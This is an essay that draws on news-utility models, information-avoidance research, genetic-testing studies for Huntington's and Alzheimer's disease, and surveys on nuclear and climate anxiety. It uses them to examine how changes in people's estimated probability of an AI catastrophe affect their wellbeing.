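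In news utility with λ at 2, the boat trip brings an expected 3.2 units of bad news and 1.6 units of relief. Many people who follow AI may be in a similar position. If they think human-level AI is likely but probably survivable, each year of steady progress should make them a little more worried, so their worry can rise for years without anything having gone worse than they expected. A sudden end to progress is unlikely but would bring them great relief.

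Carlsmith advises people who expect to become more alarmed about AI to raise their estimate of the risk now, provided that the later reaction deserves trust. Someone with a phobia of flying, for example, knows that they will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, and shouldn't raise their estimate today because of it. With AI, Carlsmith tends to trust his future self, who will have seen more.

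Raising an estimate now to account for expected alarm makes it more consistent, but may not spare anyone pain. Suppose the person at 18% corrects their estimate to 42% today and goes up to 50% when the frightening model arrives. The two rises lower their wellbeing by 48 and 16 units, or 64 in all, the same as if they had waited and gone straight from 18% to 50%. If the model disappoints, the early updater loses 48 units and regains 32, while someone who waited simply gains 8. The early updater also lives with more dread in the meantime, but has time to do something about the danger. Carlsmith cautioned that making catastrophe vivid isn't always productive, and that staying motivated and avoiding depression is a separate skill.

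In his essay, he also says he had taken it for granted that he would one day see AI characters living in a simulated world. Yet when researchers put 25 of them in a small virtual town in 2023, he felt himself becoming more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, though by his own account he had learned nothing he hadn't predicted. A news-utility model based only on changes in credence can't explain such a reaction. People who watch an alarming AI demonstration may likewise react as if to bad news, even if they expected what they saw.

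### Checking often or in batches

Kőszegi and Rabin proved that, in their model, combining two pieces of news makes a person better off as long as neither arrives later as a result. Suppose someone whose estimate is 40% reads about AI every evening, and each evening moves her estimate up or down by one point with equal chance. With λ at 2, each evening lowers her wellbeing by half a unit on average, so 30 evenings lower it by 15. If she read everything on the last evening instead, she would end the month with the same estimate, but most of the ups and downs would cancel out before she heard of them. Her net change over the month would average a little over 4 points in one direction or the other, and learning it all at once would lower her wellbeing by about 2 units.

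This benefit of reading less often comes entirely from missing rises and falls that cancel out. Ten rises of one point lower wellbeing by 20 units in total, the same as a single rise of ten points. A person who is steadily becoming more convinced of the danger would therefore gain nothing by reading less often.

If news hurts less when the outcome is far away, people should want to hear it early, which is a reason not to put off an important answer. But Kőszegi and Rabin showed that an early piece of news does more harm than good if it is weak enough and arrives on its own. Another stranger's p(doom) is very weak evidence, though it may be worth hearing at about the same time as bigger news.

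Frequent large swings in an estimate may also be a sign of error. Someone who starts at 50% and moves ten points at a time, with rises and falls equally likely, should expect to make an average of 25 moves before knowing the answer, at 0% or 100%. A person who has swung by ten points 30 times in a month and still has no idea what to believe has very likely been treating repeated opinions as fresh evidence. Reacting less would make their estimates more accurate and cause them less distress.

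### Whether bad news really weighs more

When Kőszegi and Rabin published their model, they knew of no study that had asked people directly whether they dislike getting news in pieces. They relied instead on betting experiments, in which bad news also meant losing money. In one, people could bet up to $2 on a lottery with a two-thirds chance of losing the stake and a one-third chance of multiplying it by 2.5. They bet much less when they decided and heard the result every round than when they did both every three rounds. A later experiment found that this was mostly because of how often they got results, not how often they could change their bets. The effect was larger among professional traders than among students, so experience doesn't seem to remove it.

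*Beliefs and Utility* (Falk and Zimmermann, 2016) came closer to the feeling at issue by threatening participants with 30 painful electric shocks. Each participant picked five of ten envelopes, half of which held red cards. In the main version, participants would get the shocks if at least three of their five cards were red. Some participants chose between seeing all five cards immediately and seeing one every three minutes. Because seeing the cards one at a time also meant waiting, the researchers compared these choices with those of other participants, who could only choose whether to see all the cards sooner or later.

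They found a distinct aversion to getting news in pieces, as Kőszegi and Rabin had predicted. The chance of shocks did not seem to matter, whether it was below 1%, 50% or above 99%. Each group had only about 30 people, though, so the study could have missed a moderate difference.

Experiments with money have mostly failed to find the same thing. Zimmermann (2015), in *Clumped or Piecewise?*, let people choose how to learn the result of a lottery and found little support for a systematic dislike of piecemeal news. An earlier paper of his, *Experimental Evidence on Preferences for Information*, used three designs and found no evidence for the model in any of them.

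In *Information preferences and reference points*, Peter and van Oldeniel (2023) entered 401 students in two lotteries. They described the lotteries to some students as chances to win money and to others as chances to lose money from a starting balance, though the possible final payments were identical. Among students told they could win money, 41% chose to hear both results together the next day when the alternative was one result a day. When the alternative was hearing both together a day later, 55% chose the next day. These students seemed to like getting good news in installments, while those told they could lose money showed no clear preference.

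One possible explanation is that each further point in a single update adds less feeling than the one before, which would make it better to spread good news out and deliver bad news all at once. Suppose that feeling grows with the square root of the change. A single 16-point fall in p(doom) then brings 4 units of relief, while four separate 4-point falls bring 2 units each, or 8 in total. With λ at 2, a 16-point rise brings 8 units of distress if it comes all at once and 16 if it comes in four equal parts.

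Economists call this diminishing sensitivity. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in 1979, but as *Information preference and communication* (2024) points out, almost all later work on such preferences left it out. An earlier version, *Dynamic Information Design with Diminishing Sensitivity Over News* (2019), argued that diminishing sensitivity could explain the mixed experimental results, because it implies that hearing everything at once is neither the best nor the worst way to learn something.

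Theorists disagree about how to break bad news. *Information Avoidance*, a 2017 review by Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, describes a 1985 model by David Bell, which implies that people should get good news immediately but bad news in small pieces, so that their expectations can fall slowly.

None of this shows that λ is above 1 for beliefs. Kőszegi and Rabin considered it obvious, but their evidence came from money and possessions. The later experiments recorded how people chose to hear their news, not how they felt when they heard it. Someone may choose to hear news in installments because they enjoy suspense, or all at once to get it over with. A direct test would compare people's moods after equal rises and falls in the same probability, and nobody appears to have run one on p(doom).

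Luisa Rodriguez's early high is hard to explain with the model, because λ would have to be negative for a rise in p(doom) to please her. The rise came with good news about the work she could do, which a model that tracks only p(doom) leaves out.

### Refusing to find out

If news hurts on average, people have a reason to avoid it. Golman and colleagues count someone as avoiding information only if they know it is available and would decline it even if it were free. In one study they review, 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they carried the milder type of herpes virus, and 16% did so for the type they considered more serious. In another, 18% of people at high risk of HIV who took a test didn't return for the result, and 23% of these said they were afraid of it.

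People are much more willing to learn a result when they can do something about it. In one study, between 33% and 47% of people said they would take a test for a condition with no treatment, and between 80% and 93% said they would if a treatment existed. Someone who sees no way to reduce AI risk, or to prepare for it, may avoid the subject for the same reason.

Even so, Golman and colleagues object that models based on loss aversion predict far more avoidance than people show. Participants in one experiment paid to learn a fact that didn't affect their best choice. Curiosity seems strong enough to overcome a good deal of expected pain. A wish to avoid bad news can't explain why the content writer kept searching although it was making her miserable.

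Attention matters as well as belief. Investors log in to their accounts less often when the market has fallen. When it has risen, some log in several times over a weekend, even though trading has stopped and the figures can't have changed. They already know roughly how they are doing and seem to be choosing how much to think about it. Falk and Zimmermann found something similar with the shocks. Most participants wanted to hear about them sooner, but hearing later became more attractive when they had a quiz to distract them while they waited.

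Some people who refuse accurate information will accept it in another form. *OK, doc—just give it to me…skewed?*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study in which some people turned down highly accurate sources. Almost all of them also turned down sources whose good news was frequent but unreliable and whose bad news was rare but accurate. A substantial share accepted the opposite kind, whose good news was rare but reliable and whose bad news was frequent but weak. A friend who promises to get in touch only if researchers find a dependable way to keep AI under control would be such a source. Each month without a message would be mildly discouraging, but a message would be a great relief.

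### What avoidance costs

Standard economic theory holds that free information can't make a person worse off, because they can always ignore it and may be able to use it. The report that makes the person feel worse by 3.75 units on average could therefore still be worth reading. Suppose they would leave their job to work on AI safety if their estimate rose to 25%, and would consider that change worth 40 units. There is a 1/4 chance of this, so the report is worth 10 units as a guide to action, well above the 3.75 units lost in how they feel. If they would live the same way at 5%, 10% and 25%, the report only affects how they feel.

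A person who avoids bad news may harm others. Someone who won't take an HIV test can infect a partner, and managers who won't hear criticism leave their staff to deal with the mistakes. A member of the public who stops reading about AI risk affects few people besides themselves, but an AI company's head of safety who did the same could harm a great many, even if it made that person feel much better.

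Avoiding an answer may not even make people feel better. Golman and colleagues describe a study of patients who had undergone a colostomy or a similar bowel operation. Those who knew that theirs was permanent became happier over the following six months, until they were as satisfied with life as the general population. Those whose operation might be reversible started out slightly happier but became steadily more miserable. People who avoid an answer leave themselves in a similar state of not knowing, although these patients weren't avoiding anything. People who worry about AI can't get the kind of certainty that helped the first group, because no test can show whether a catastrophe is coming.

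Avoiding information is still sometimes reasonable. Golman and colleagues treat the pleasure and pain people get from their beliefs as a legitimate part of their welfare. Someone who has already decided what to do about AI, and wouldn't change course whatever the next report contained, loses little by not reading it. Persuading oneself that the danger is small is different, because it could lead to worse decisions.

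### Does owning up to the truth make it worse?

Some people who take AI risk seriously encourage each other with the Litany of Gendlin, a short text in which the philosopher and psychotherapist Eugene Gendlin says, roughly, that what is true is already so, that owning up to it doesn't make it worse, and that people can bear the truth because they are already enduring it. Golman and colleagues begin their review with the opposite view, from *Othello*. Othello says he slept well as long as he didn't suspect his wife, and concludes that a man who never learns of a theft has not been robbed.

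Gendlin was right that learning about a danger doesn't make the world more dangerous. If AI systems are on course to escape human control, they were on that course before anyone read an argument about it. Reading one may make their escape less likely if the reader does something useful.

His argument is weaker when applied to the person who finds out. If an evening's reading moves someone's estimate from 2% to 20%, she loses 36 units that night with λ at 2, and in the anticipatory model she feels more dread for as long as she stays at 20%. She was not already enduring this. A patient with an undiagnosed illness may already have symptoms, but nobody has yet suffered from a future extinction.

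The litany is more convincing for people who already suspect the worst. Someone whose estimate swings between 5% and 60%, and who dreads every headline, already feels much of the distress that would come with believing 60%. Settling on 30% might be less distressing than continuing to swing.

Facing up to bad news means accepting a fact, whereas an argument about p(doom) gives people only a reason to change their estimate. The argument may be persuasive but wrong, and they may reject it a month later. If a mistaken paper moves a reader from 10% to 30%, she feels all the pain of bad news without having faced up to a fact, and her estimate is further from the truth than before.

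## What happens after people learn that a grave personal risk is higher or lower

A healthy person can learn from some medical tests that they will almost certainly develop a fatal disease, or that they almost certainly won't. An argument about AI can't provide that sort of fact. Researchers have followed people for years after such test results, and these studies are the closest thing to an experiment in changing someone's probability of disaster.

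### From 50% to almost 0% or 100%

Huntington's disease is an inherited brain disease that usually begins in middle age and causes involuntary movements, dementia and changes in mood. It is fatal, and doctors could not stop it when these studies took place. Each child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the faulty gene, and nearly everyone who inherits it falls ill if they live long enough. Staying healthy is therefore mildly good news for someone at risk, because if they have no symptoms by the age at which half of carriers do, their chance of carrying the gene has dropped from 50% to about 33%.

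Clinics began offering predictive tests for Huntington's disease in 1986, seven years before researchers identified the gene. Until then, laboratories traced nearby stretches of DNA through a family to estimate how likely a person was to be a carrier. Wexler (1992) noted in *The Tiresias complex* that these tests only changed a person's odds, which put some people off, and that many programs called a result uninformative unless it put the person's risk at 96% or above, or at 4% or below. Going from 50% to 96% multiplies a person's odds by 24, while an argument that raises someone's p(doom) from 10% to 20% multiplies their odds by only 2.25.

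*The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (Wiggins, Whyte and colleagues, 1992) followed 135 people in the Canadian testing program. Their risk of the disease rose for 37, fell for 58 and stayed the same for 40. All received counseling before and after the test. They filled in questionnaires on general distress, depression and wellbeing before the test, then 7 to 10 days, six months and twelve months after their results.

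Those with good news reported less distress than before the test at every follow-up. Those with bad news, including people who now expected to die of the disease, showed no significant change on any measure at any follow-up, and their distress and depression declined slightly over the year. Those whose risk stayed the same had lower wellbeing than before the test at every follow-up, and after a year they were more depressed and had lower wellbeing than either of the other groups.

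People inherit the gene by chance, so comparing those who got good and bad results gives much better evidence of cause and effect than surveying people with different p(doom) figures. However, a modest rise in distress among only 37 people could have gone unnoticed.

The wellbeing of the other 40 fell even though they had been just as uncertain before they applied, so they may have suffered more from losing the hope of an answer than from the uncertainty itself. Their result therefore doesn't prove that not knowing is worse than getting bad news. They also weren't selected by chance in the same way, because whether the early tests worked depended partly on the structure of a person's family and on which relatives could supply DNA. Someone whose affected relatives had all died was less likely to get an answer and may have had a harder time for other reasons.

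Even a near-certain test result doesn't always change what a person believes about their risk. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University asked people to state their own risk at 16 points before and after testing for Huntington's disease. *Risk perception before and after presymptomatic genetic testing for Huntington's disease* (Stuttgen, Dvoskin and colleagues, 2018) examined the answers of 186 of them and found that perceived risk did not always change in line with their test results. A blog post about AI is even less likely than a laboratory report to settle what someone believes.

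### People who struggled after good news

By the start of 1991, 105 people in the Canadian program had learned that their risk was lower. *Predictive testing for Huntington disease in Canada* (Huggins, Bloch and colleagues, 1992) reported that about 10% of them had trouble coping with the news. Some had made irreversible decisions because they believed they would develop the disease. Others had expected good news to improve their lives far more than it did. Unlike people who received bad news, this group struggled most between 2 and 12 months after the result, so a study that stopped after a few weeks would have missed most of the trouble.

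This is consistent with what Wiggins and colleagues found. If nine people in ten feel better and one feels worse, the group's average still improves.

A Dutch study suggests another reason why good news can bring less relief than people expect. People who learned that they didn't have the gene felt less hopeless a week later, but the improvement didn't last, and after three years their thoughts about the disease were as intrusive as before the test. Many still had affected relatives, and some felt guilty about having been spared. Their partners, who could stop worrying about them, had improved more.

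Surprise seems to matter too. CancerNetwork's *How People Respond to Gene Testing for Adult Onset Disorders* reports a talk in which the researcher Ann-Marie Codori said that people reacted worse to results they hadn't expected. News utility predicts this, since an unexpected result changes beliefs more. Codori also said that good news could produce bad reactions, and that people who learn they have a dangerous gene sometimes become fatalistic and stop going for check-ups that could help them.

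### Severe reactions

Before testing for Huntington's disease began, doctors worried that bad results would lead to suicides. *A Worldwide Assessment of the Frequency of Suicide, Suicide Attempts* (Almqvist et al., 1999) reports questionnaire results from testing centers around the world, covering 4,527 people who had been tested. Five had died by suicide, 21 had attempted it and 18 had been hospitalized for psychiatric reasons, a total of 44 people, or just under 1%.

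More than half of the 44, including all five who died, already had signs of the disease, which can itself cause depression. Thirteen people without symptoms had a crisis in the first year, and 11 of them had received bad news. People who were unemployed or had had psychiatric problems in the previous five years were at greater risk. Crises were about as common among people who had learned only that their odds had changed as among those who had a definite answer, though 44 cases are too few to rule out a difference.

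We can't tell from the 1% figure how many crises the tests caused, because Almqvist and colleagues had no comparison group of at-risk people who had never been tested. The figure may also be too low, since centers don't hear about everything that happens to former patients. *To know or not to know* (2007), a later review, described the problems of suicidal thinking and suicide in Huntington's disease as much the same worldwide as they had been two decades earlier, around when testing began.

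People who drop out of follow-up studies may also be the ones doing worst. The Dutch researchers lost about a quarter of their participants within three years. Relatives told them that some carriers who had coped well at first became severely depressed or suicidal once doctors confirmed that the disease had begun. A later follow-up showed that the carriers who dropped out had been more distressed than the others even before the test.

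### Alzheimer's disease: a smaller change of odds

About a quarter of people carry ε4, a variant of the APOE gene that makes Alzheimer's disease more likely but not certain. People without the variant can still develop the disease. Learning one's APOE result is therefore more like reading a strong argument about AI than taking a Huntington's test.

*Disclosure of APOE Genotype for Risk of Alzheimer's Disease* (Green, Roberts and colleagues, 2009) reports on the REVEAL trial of 162 healthy adults, each with a parent who had had Alzheimer's. The trial randomly assigned 111 of them to learn their APOE genotype and 51 not to. Everyone saw a chart of the risk for people with an affected parent or sibling, and the first group's chart also showed the risk for people with their genotype. A counselor had told all the participants beforehand that the result would bring no medical benefit.

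Over the following year, anxiety averaged 4.5 among people who learned their result and 4.4 among those who didn't, on a scale from 0 to 63. Depression averaged 8.8 and 8.7, on a scale from 0 to 60. Even people who learned they had ε4 were not clearly more anxious or depressed, on average, than those who didn't learn their result. Their anxiety was 0.4 points higher, which could easily be chance, and the data ruled out a difference of more than about 2 points.

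A third questionnaire measured distress over the test itself, such as unwanted thoughts about it, on a scale from 0 to 75. Green and colleagues treated a difference of 5 points as large enough to matter and a score of 20 or more as possibly serious.

| Average distress about the test | 6 weeks | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't learn their result | 6.7 | 8.9 | 7.7 |
| Learned they had ε4 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 8.5 |
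| Learned they didn't have ε4 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Learning that they carried ε4 was followed by slightly more distress at six weeks, but that difference could be due to chance, and it had disappeared by six months. The largest difference between people who learned their result and people who didn't was the relief at six months among those who learned they didn't carry ε4. This fits poorly with the idea that bad news affects people more than good news does. But the questionnaire doesn't measure pleasure, and six weeks is too late to capture how people felt on the day they got their results.

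People with ε4 were more likely than people without it to say that learning their result had affected them badly overall, so they had understood it. But they were no less likely to say that they would take the test again. Some people in the group that didn't learn their results were annoyed about it, and 16% of that group left the study, compared with 5% of the group that did.

Thirteen people's scores rose high enough for staff to check on them. Six had learned they had ε4, four had learned they didn't, and three hadn't been told either way. All thirteen attributed how they felt to something else, such as illness in the family or stress at work. But the ε4 group had only 53 people, so a severe reaction that affects one person in 50 would have had about a one-in-three chance of not appearing.

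Anxiety and depression before the test strongly predicted anxiety and depression after it. The design may have made the results look better than they would elsewhere, because Green and colleagues excluded people with high scores at the start. Many others dropped out on their own. Only 183 of the 301 people who did a first telephone interview went on to give blood.

Roberts (2013), a REVEAL investigator, summarized that trial and the ones that followed it, which together included 699 relatives of Alzheimer's patients. Asked about the impact of the risk information, 59% called it positive, 27% neutral and 14% negative.

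Later research tested whether the long counseling sessions were necessary. *A randomized noninferiority trial of condensed protocols for genetic risk disclosure* (Green, 2015) compared the standard procedure with shorter ones, led by a counselor or a doctor, among 343 adults. A year later, people who had gone through the shorter versions were no more anxious or depressed than the others. Similarly, Grill and colleagues reported in 2020 that healthy older people who learned they had abnormal results on brain scans that can show early signs of Alzheimer's did not become much more anxious or depressed in the short term. These people had volunteered for a drug trial, so they had a reason to want the answer and something to do about it.

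### Stress and unpredictability

After the Canadian results, researchers suspected that uncertainty itself is a burden. Laboratory experiments can test this more directly, though only over a few minutes.

de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans*, had 45 people play a computer game in which snakes hid under rocks. On each of 320 turns, players saw one of two rocks and guessed whether there was a snake underneath. Whenever there was, they received a painful shock to the hand, whatever they had guessed. If one rock hid a snake 90% of the time, the other did so 10% of the time. These odds changed every 30 turns or so without warning, and players had to work them out from experience. Every few turns they rated how stressed they felt.

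The researchers used a model of learning to estimate each player's credence in a shock on every turn. If that credence is *p*, the uncertainty about what will happen is

*p* × (1 − *p*).

Uncertainty here is the probability of a shock multiplied by the probability of no shock. It is 0 when a shock is certain or impossible, 0.09 when the probability of a shock is 10% or 90%, and highest, at 0.25, when the probability is 50%. Players reported the most stress when uncertainty was highest. Their pupils were also wider and their skin conducted electricity better, both of which are bodily signs of stress. The players whose stress rose and fell most closely with uncertainty were also better at guessing, so the stress may have been useful.

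Predictable periods were less stressful than unpredictable ones with roughly the same number of shocks, but this doesn't show that a 90% chance of a shock is less stressful than a 50% chance. The two rocks had opposite odds, so if both rocks came up equally often, about half of the turns would have ended in a shock whether the odds were 90/10 or 50/50. *Dread of uncertain pain* (Huang, Shang and colleagues, 2017) came closer to comparing a 90% chance with a 50% chance. In that study, a shock always followed one signal and followed another half the time, and people were more anxious about the second signal.

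Both results seem to conflict with the countdown experiments from around 1970, in which the stated probability of a shock had almost no effect on people's bodily reactions. One likely reason is that de Berker's players had learned the odds by receiving shocks, while the earlier participants had only heard a number. Someone with a p(doom) is like the earlier participants, because nobody can learn the frequency of AI catastrophes from experience.

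The experiment also separated uncertainty about the next outcome from uncertainty about the odds. Early in the season, a football fan may not know how good a team is, and even after learning that, the fan can't be sure who will win a match. Predicting stress required only uncertainty about the outcome. Someone who wavers between 5% and 75% is no less sure of the outcome than someone who has settled on 40%, so the experiment doesn't support the idea that wavering is more stressful. But participants didn't have to decide how to live based on the odds, and de Berker and colleagues don't claim that stress lasting for months works the same way.

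If the formula did apply to AI, an alarming argument would usually increase uncertainty, whereas a Huntington's test reduces it. A test result that raises someone's estimated risk from 50% to 96% lowers the formula's value from 0.25 to 0.04, so the bad news also brings relief from uncertainty. An argument that raises someone's estimate of the risk from AI from 10% to 20% increases the value from 0.09 to 0.16, leaving them with more to fear and less sure what will happen.

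### People who find uncertainty hard to bear

Some people find it much harder than others to tolerate not knowing. Psychologists call this trait intolerance of uncertainty, and since the 1990s they have measured it with questionnaires about, for example, how much unforeseen events upset a person. People who score high tend to worry more, including about small things. This correlation alone doesn't show that the intolerance causes the worry, since years of worrying could also make uncertainty harder to tolerate.

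A 2000 experiment by Ladouceur, Gosselin and Dugas is better evidence. People played a roulette game, and the experimenters made remarks that led some of them to see their chance of losing as less acceptable. Those players worried more about the result, though their chances were the same as everyone else's. The worry was mild and brief, but the experiment shows that worry can depend on how people regard a probability as well as on its size.

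In de Berker's experiment, uncertainty generally made pupils widen, but people with greater intolerance of uncertainty tended to have smaller pupils. This was a minor finding from a group of about 20 people, so it may mean very little.

Someone with this trait may gain little from an argument that lowers their p(doom) from 10% to 5%, because they still won't know what will happen. They may also keep looking for a more definite answer, as the content writer did. They would also be among the most likely to apply for a medical test that could give them certainty, so people at risk of Huntington's disease who didn't ask for testing might benefit less from it than those who did.

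### How long bad news hurts

People who imagine learning that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease usually expect to be devastated for years. The psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson have argued that people regularly overestimate how badly and how long such events will hurt. In a study they published with colleagues in 1998, young academics predicted that they would be much less happy for about five years if their university refused them a permanent post. Academics who had been refused within the past five years were about as happy as those who had got the post.

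Gilbert and Wilson give two main reasons why people overestimate how much an event will affect their feelings. People picture the event by itself and forget that they will still cook meals, see friends and watch television. They also underestimate how well they come to terms with things, as when an academic who is turned down for a job decides that the department was unpleasant anyway.

Linda Levine and colleagues argued in 2012 that much of this error comes from how researchers ask their questions. Someone predicting how she would feel about losing an election may think of the moments when the loss is on her mind. When a researcher later asks how she feels in general, she reports on her whole day. Levine's team found that people predicted the strength of their feelings fairly well when both questions were about the same thing. Gilbert and Wilson replied that people also overestimate their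 feelings in many studies that avoid this problem. Both sides could be partly right, in which case the error is real but smaller than the early studies implied.

People also don't adapt to everything. Richard Lucas used surveys that followed thousands of German and British households for years, and found that people who became severely disabled were less satisfied with life afterwards and recovered little. A disability interferes with daily life, whereas learning that one has a dangerous gene doesn't immediately change one's job or body. A higher p(doom) also leaves daily life unchanged for most people, so there is reason to expect them to get used to it.

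There is also a reason to expect the opposite. Wilson and Gilbert think people stop reacting to an event once they have explained it to themselves, and that their feelings last longer when they can't. This fits the bowel patients who did better when they knew their operation was permanent. Someone who has just raised their p(doom) from 10% to 20% has no settled outcome to come to terms with, and the next news story about AI may make them start again.

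Adaptation can also reverse. The Dutch researchers followed 142 tested people for seven to ten years. Carriers were upset right after the result, and their outlook improved somewhat over the next two or three years, but it became more pessimistic as they approached the usual age of onset. Most other studies ended before that point. Someone who has been calm for years about a 50% chance of catastrophe by 2040 might likewise find it much harder to stay calm in 2038, even if their estimate is still 50%.

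### Where the comparison with AI fails

| | Huntington's test | Alzheimer's gene test | Argument about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical change in probability | 50% to almost 0% or 100% | A moderate rise or fall | For example, 10% to 20% |
| How people come to the news | They ask for it | They ask for it | Often by accident |
| Support | Counseling before and after | Counseling before and after | Usually none |
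| Chance that later news reverses it | Very small | Small | Considerable |
| Who is in danger | The person and perhaps their children | The person | Everyone |

Everyone in these studies had asked for the news, knew that it might be bad and had time to prepare. Millions of the people who saw Jacob Coxon's post had only opened an app. Huntington's testing can also give people news they didn't ask for. If someone with an affected grandparent tests positive, the parent in between must have the gene too, whether or not that parent wanted to know. In one report of such cases, tested people said that four of their parents (22%) had reacted badly. One had died by suicide and three had become depressed. The numbers are tiny and come from the children's accounts, but these outcomes are far worse than any in the main studies.

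The lack of support also makes AI a harder case. Green's later trial suggests that long counseling isn't essential, but even in its shortest version, a professional explained the result. Carriers of the Huntington's gene also had families who accepted that the danger was real, unlike the content writer's family.

Early Huntington's tests occasionally gave the wrong answer. When a direct test became available, researchers found six people whose earlier results had been seriously misleading. Three went from a lower risk to a higher one, and three went the other way. An argument about AI can also turn out to be wrong, so these six people are a much better comparison for someone who follows the AI debate than the others in the Huntington's studies, whose results stayed the same. But six people are too few to show how such reversals usually feel, and no one appears to have studied a larger group.

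People who learned they would almost certainly develop Huntington's disease were no worse off a year later. This is the most encouraging finding, but also one of the least likely to apply to AI risk, because the test ended their uncertainty. They could decide whether to have children and how to spend the years before the disease began. Someone whose p(doom) rises from 10% to 20% still doesn't know which plans to change. An AI catastrophe could also kill everyone a person loves, which Huntington's would not, although even the Huntington's result was harder on partners with children. In the Dutch study, they were more distressed after learning that their partner was a carrier than those without children. A threat to everyone may feel different in other ways, and studies of nuclear war and climate change are better evidence of this than studies of genetic testing.

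### What may carry over

The Alzheimer's trials are a better guide to how people respond to AI risk, because they changed participants' estimated odds without settling whether they would get the disease, and participants could do little about the result. They suggest that a calm person who seeks information about AI risk and raises their estimate somewhat will probably be a little more distressed for some weeks, and may then return to about their earlier level of distress. Frequent alarming news could prevent that return by reminding them of the danger. The trials are much less informative about people who are already very anxious, since Green and colleagues excluded them.

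Earlier distress probably predicts distress after people change their minds about AI catastrophe, as it does after they learn their genetic risk. In the worldwide count, too, people with recent psychiatric problems were more likely to have a crisis. Averages could hide the few people who react very badly, as they could have in every study here.

Good news about AI may bring relief to people who feared the worst, though a minority may find it unexpectedly hard. Suppose someone puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 60%, spends her pension savings and decides not to have children. At 45, she reads an argument that convinces her the chance is only 10%. Huggins and colleagues found irreversible decisions like hers among people who struggled after a good result. She might feel wonderful for the first few weeks, and a questionnaire sent then would miss any difficulty that came later.

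## What nuclear fear, climate anxiety, the pandemic and failed prophecies show

An AI catastrophe would threaten everyone at once, unlike the gene for Huntington's disease, which threatens one family. Nuclear war, climate change, COVID-19 and the end of the world foretold in religious prophecies resemble AI in this respect. Researchers have often studied how people feel about these threats, but seldom whether a change in belief came before a change in wellbeing. In the best attempt, researchers repeatedly asked the same people during the pandemic how likely they thought they were to die.

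### Nuclear war

Surveys in the 1980s found that fear of nuclear war was common among adolescents, and more common among girls than boys. *Fear of nuclear war increases the risk of common mental disorders* (Poikolainen, Aalto-Setälä and colleagues, 2004) reports that several surveys linked this fear to distress, while one psychologist associated worry about nuclear war with good mental health. The surveys linking the fear to distress questioned each person only once, so they couldn't show whether the fear or the distress came first.

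Poikolainen and colleagues followed Finnish high-school students for five years. In the weeks before the Gulf War began in January 1991, they asked the students, who were about 17 on average, how often they had feared nuclear war in the past four weeks. Just under half of the 1,493 who answered gave their names so that the researchers could contact them again. In 1995, 92% of this group completed the General Health Questionnaire, which asks about recent problems such as strain, sleeplessness and being unable to cope. The researchers treated a score of 5 or more out of 36 as a sign of a common mental disorder. They excluded anyone who had used mental health services by 1991 and analyzed the remaining 626.

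| Fear of nuclear war in 1990–91 | People | High score in 1995 | Odds ratio after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 262 | 24% | 1 |
| Less than once a week | 223 | 32% | 1.35 |
| Once a week or more | 141 | 42% | 2.01 |

Among those who feared nuclear war at least weekly, 59 had a high score and 82 did not, or odds of 0.72. Among those who never feared it, 63 had a high score and 199 did not, or odds of 0.32. The odds ratio is therefore 2.27. It fell to 2.01 after the researchers adjusted for anxious temperament and for immature ways of dealing with stress, such as denial. The plausible range for the adjusted ratio is 1.26 to 3.21, so chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference. The smaller difference for people who were afraid less than once a week could be due to chance.

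Temperament predicted later problems better than fear of war did. The odds of a high score were about 4.5 times as high for students with the most anxious temperaments as for the calmest. Self-esteem, social support and upsetting events didn't explain the link with nuclear fear. But the researchers didn't give the General Health Questionnaire in 1990, so some of the students who scored high in 1995 may have been in much the same state then.

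The students reported how often they felt afraid, which is weak evidence of how likely they thought war was. A student who expected a nuclear war but rarely thought about it would have counted as unafraid. The study also didn't track changes in fear. By 1995 the Soviet Union had collapsed and both sides had begun to cut their arsenals, so most of these young people had good reason to think nuclear war less likely than before, but those who had been most afraid were still doing worse. Poikolainen and colleagues accept that frequent fear at 17 may have done lasting harm, or may have been an early sign of a vulnerability that would have affected them anyway.

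Nuclear fear returned when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. *Fear of war and mental health in Germany* (Hajek, Kretzler and König, 2022) reports a survey of 3,091 adults taken three weeks later. Those who were more afraid of nuclear war were more likely to have symptoms of depression, with an odds ratio of 1.22. The odds ratio for fear of conventional war was 1.25. Fear of a war that might end civilization was therefore no more closely linked to depression than fear of a conventional one, although many people presumably feared both.

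In *Nuclear Anxiety Amid the Russian-Ukrainian War 2022 (RUW-22)*, nearly a quarter of the Czech students surveyed had begun preparing for a nuclear accident, for example by stockpiling food or finding the nearest shelter. The more fearful students had higher depression and anxiety scores. But both of these studies surveyed people only once.

### Climate change

In 2021 Caroline Hickman and colleagues published a survey of 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries. According to *International Conference on Population and Development (ICPD) Programme of Action*, 59% were very or extremely worried about climate change, and more than 45% said their feelings about it harmed their daily lives. *How children make sense of climate change* reports that 56% believed "humanity is doomed". If the share reporting harm was about 46%, at least a tenth of the sample must have believed this without reporting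 such harm. Some may have taken "doomed" to mean a much worse future rather than extinction.

Respondents who thought their governments were failing to act and felt betrayed by this were more distressed. Part of their distress may therefore have come from how they thought adults were behaving. Evidence that the planet would warm less than expected might not relieve that part of it much.

Worry about the climate has probably grown since the 2000s. *Investigating perspectives and emotions on climate change among children and adolescents* contrasts Hickman's survey, in which 84% were at least moderately worried, with a Swedish one from 2009, in which 38% of adolescents worried little or not at all. The countries and questions differed, so the size of the increase is uncertain. The two surveys also had different respondents, so comparing them can't show what happened to the wellbeing of people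 who became more worried.

*Estimating the impacts of climate distress amongst an Australian youth population* measured climate distress twice, a year apart. The average fell from 18.8 to 18.2, a very small change given that scores typically differed from the average by about 10 points. Some people may still have become much more distressed while others recovered. At the start, 91% agreed that they were worried about the effects of climate change, but participants rated "concerned" highest among their emotions and "depressed" lowest. Most (71.5%) did not believe their own actions were making a difference.

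It is hard to say whether climate worry leads to poor mental health, partly because researchers don't agree on what they are measuring. *Scoping review: climate change-related anxiety and worry* found that researchers use terms such as climate anxiety, worry, concern and distress inconsistently, sometimes for thoughts and sometimes for feelings or trouble functioning. If a climate anxiety questionnaire asks whether worry about the climate keeps people from sleeping or working, people with poor mental health will tend to score high almost by definition. A scale of distress about AI could easily have the same fault.

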